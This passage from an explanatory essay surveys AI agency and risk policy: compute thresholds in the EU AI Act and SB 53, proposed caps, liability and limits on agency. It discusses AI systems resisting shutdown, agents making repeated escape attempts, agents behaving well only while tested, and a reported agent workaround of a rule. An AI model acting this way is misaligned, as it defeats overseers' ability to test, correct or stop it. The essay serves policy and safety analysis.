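Greater intelligence could also lead to more attempts to resist shutdown, since a system that doesn't understand shutdown has no reason to resist it. The two effects work in opposite directions, so we can't assume that the chance of an attempt depends on agency alone.

Agency can also affect the chance of success. An agent that runs unattended can keep trying, and if each attempt independently has a chance s of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)^n. With s = 0.001 and 1,000 attempts, this is 63%. The chance is lower in most real cases, because an attack beyond a weak agent's ability will probably fail every time, and people are likely to step in after the first few attempts. This suggests that weak agents are more dangerous where nobody notices their failures.

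The model gives failed attempts no weight, but they may serve as warnings. Carlsmith expects serious failures of early systems could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in some countries. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their agents' internet access in testing. Experience with weak agents might therefore make later, stronger ones safer. It would help less if capabilities grew so fast that people had little time to act between a warning and a disaster.

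### Laws that use computation as a threshold

The main laws on advanced AI in the European Union and California place special duties on developers of the models trained with the most computation. The laws use computation to identify highly capable models, but they don't prohibit anyone from building such models.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that regulators presume such capabilities if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the threshold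 as a way to capture the most advanced models of the time.

California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, the law requires developers of the largest models to produce safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

Computation appeals to regulators because developers can estimate it before training begins, but can test a model's abilities only once it exists. Large-scale training also needs scarce, expensive chips, so rules based on computation affect only a few companies. But Aguirre calls computation a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and both proxies are imprecise.

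Training computation becomes a less reliable measure of capability as methods improve. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 2 × 10^25 operations to train this year is above the European threshold, but an equally capable model next year would take about 7 × 10^24 and be below it. Better scaffolding can also make a finished model more useful without further training.

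Lawmakers anticipated that these rules might need to change. The AI Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and that regulators should supplement it with tests of capability. In the text of its law, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require more legislation.

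The connection between capability and risk is loose partly because a count of training operations doesn't measure agency. An oracle and an agent built on the same model have the same count, although their risks differ by a factor of 100 in the first table above. The AI Act does take some account of agency. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the criteria the Commission considers when it designates a model on its own initiative, which include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use, as well as its size, training data and computation.

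Aguirre wants actual limits on computation. He proposes an international cap of 10^27 operations on the total computation that goes into any model's output, 100 times the European threshold. A second cap would limit the speed at which models run to 10^20 operations per second. This would restrict agents directly, since a slower system can take fewer actions before someone notices a problem.

Chips could help enforce these caps. For example, an authority could license a fixed amount of computation at a time, and stop a running model by refusing to renew the licence. Aguirre concedes that better algorithms might require lower caps, and that as chips get faster, the rules would apply to smaller groups of them.

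### Proposals to limit agency

In 2024, Michael Cohen and colleagues, including Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argued in the journal *Science* that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Such an agent chooses plans that it expects to serve a goal well over a long period. Cohen and colleagues doubt that testing could show that such an agent is safe. A capable agent might recognise a test and behave well until it was over, and a test that gave the agent real opportunities to do harm would itself be dangerous.

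This proposal restricts the combination of intelligence and agency, so developers could still build weak agents with long-term goals, or very capable systems that don't plan far ahead. But a regulator would have to determine how far ahead a neural network plans, and nobody can read that from its weights. A company could also split up the planning, so that its model chooses only the next step each time while the scaffolding stores a five-year plan in a text file.

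Boddy and Joseph would regulate agency more directly, using the three dimensions they hope to measure from a model's internal activity. They suggest four kinds of rule:

- Developers would have to test high-risk agents before release and show that they stay within a stated level of agency, even under adversarial conditions.
- Limits would vary by use. A system that runs critical infrastructure might need to persist with its objectives but have little freedom to act on its own assumptions.
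- Insurers would charge more for systems with greater agency, which would give companies a financial reason to limit it.
- Governments would set an absolute ceiling, similar to an emissions standard, and prohibit anyone from developing or using systems above it.

None of these rules can work until someone shows that the measurements are reliable. Even accurate measurements would describe only the model. If the scaffolding repeats the goal at every step and restarts the model whenever it stops before reaching the goal, the whole system could be far more persistent than the model alone.

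*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues for a limit at the highest level of autonomy. It links greater agency to higher risks of security and privacy breaches, of spreading false information, and of systems escaping human control. But greater agency can also bring more benefits, including more efficient and useful help from agents. Limiting autonomy wouldn't correct the underlying model's mistakes, which can affect a system at any level of autonomy.

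Companies can limit their own models. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal. The code would require Microsoft's models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task if they could only complete it by working around a rule. The second requirement addresses the kind of workaround that Anthropic reported in October.

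The draft code is voluntary, and Microsoft had not yet used it in training when it appeared. A company can also weaken such a code if competitors' agents finish more tasks. Even if Microsoft trains a model to follow the code, later training could undo some of the effect. In Hahm and colleagues' experiments, extra training on harmless coding tasks weakened refusals.

### Agency added after release

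The most general objection to limits on agency is that they have to keep working after the developer has finished. If Gwern is right that people prefer completed work to advice, many customers will want to turn an oracle into an agent. Suppose one in ten users of the capable oracle in the first table above does this. The average risk is then 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.0055. That is 11 times the risk if everyone complied, but about a ninth of the risk if every copy were an agent. A limit can therefore be worth having even if some people evade it, though those few would account for most of the remaining risk.

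Aguirre's liability proposal deals with part of this problem. Normally, someone who suffers harm has to show that a company was at fault. For systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, Aguirre would make companies liable even without fault, and in some cases make individuals criminally liable. The ordinary rules would apply if a developer showed that its system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it has sufficient guarantees of safety and control. The strict rules would cover people who operate such a system as well as those who create it, and a victim could recover the full damages from any one of them. A customer who turned an oracle into a dangerous agent would therefore share the liability.

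This liability gives the developer a reason to check what customers build, at least if a court might decide that the oracle was never reliably passive. It has less effect on a criminal or a small firm that could never pay for a catastrophe. Aguirre agrees that liability alone can't prevent large-scale harm, and also wants licensing.

Matteucci and colleagues suggest that regulators first look for signs that a system is highly capable, then evaluate only the highly capable ones for agent-like behaviour, strategic awareness and long-range planning. This would spare most developers the second, harder evaluation. Matteucci and colleagues think that systems with little of these traits could still help to develop new drugs, materials and sources of energy. They expect the restrictions to most affect long-term financial planning, military operations and autonomous scientific discovery. Companies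 and governments also compete hardest in those fields, so they would have strong reasons to seek exemptions.

Any of these schemes is easier to enforce when the developer keeps the weights secret and can cut off customers who run its oracle in a loop. If the developer publishes the weights, Aguirre notes, people can usually remove the built-in safety measures. The last dependable chance to reduce such a model's risk is before release, when the developer can still decide what the model knows and how capable it is.
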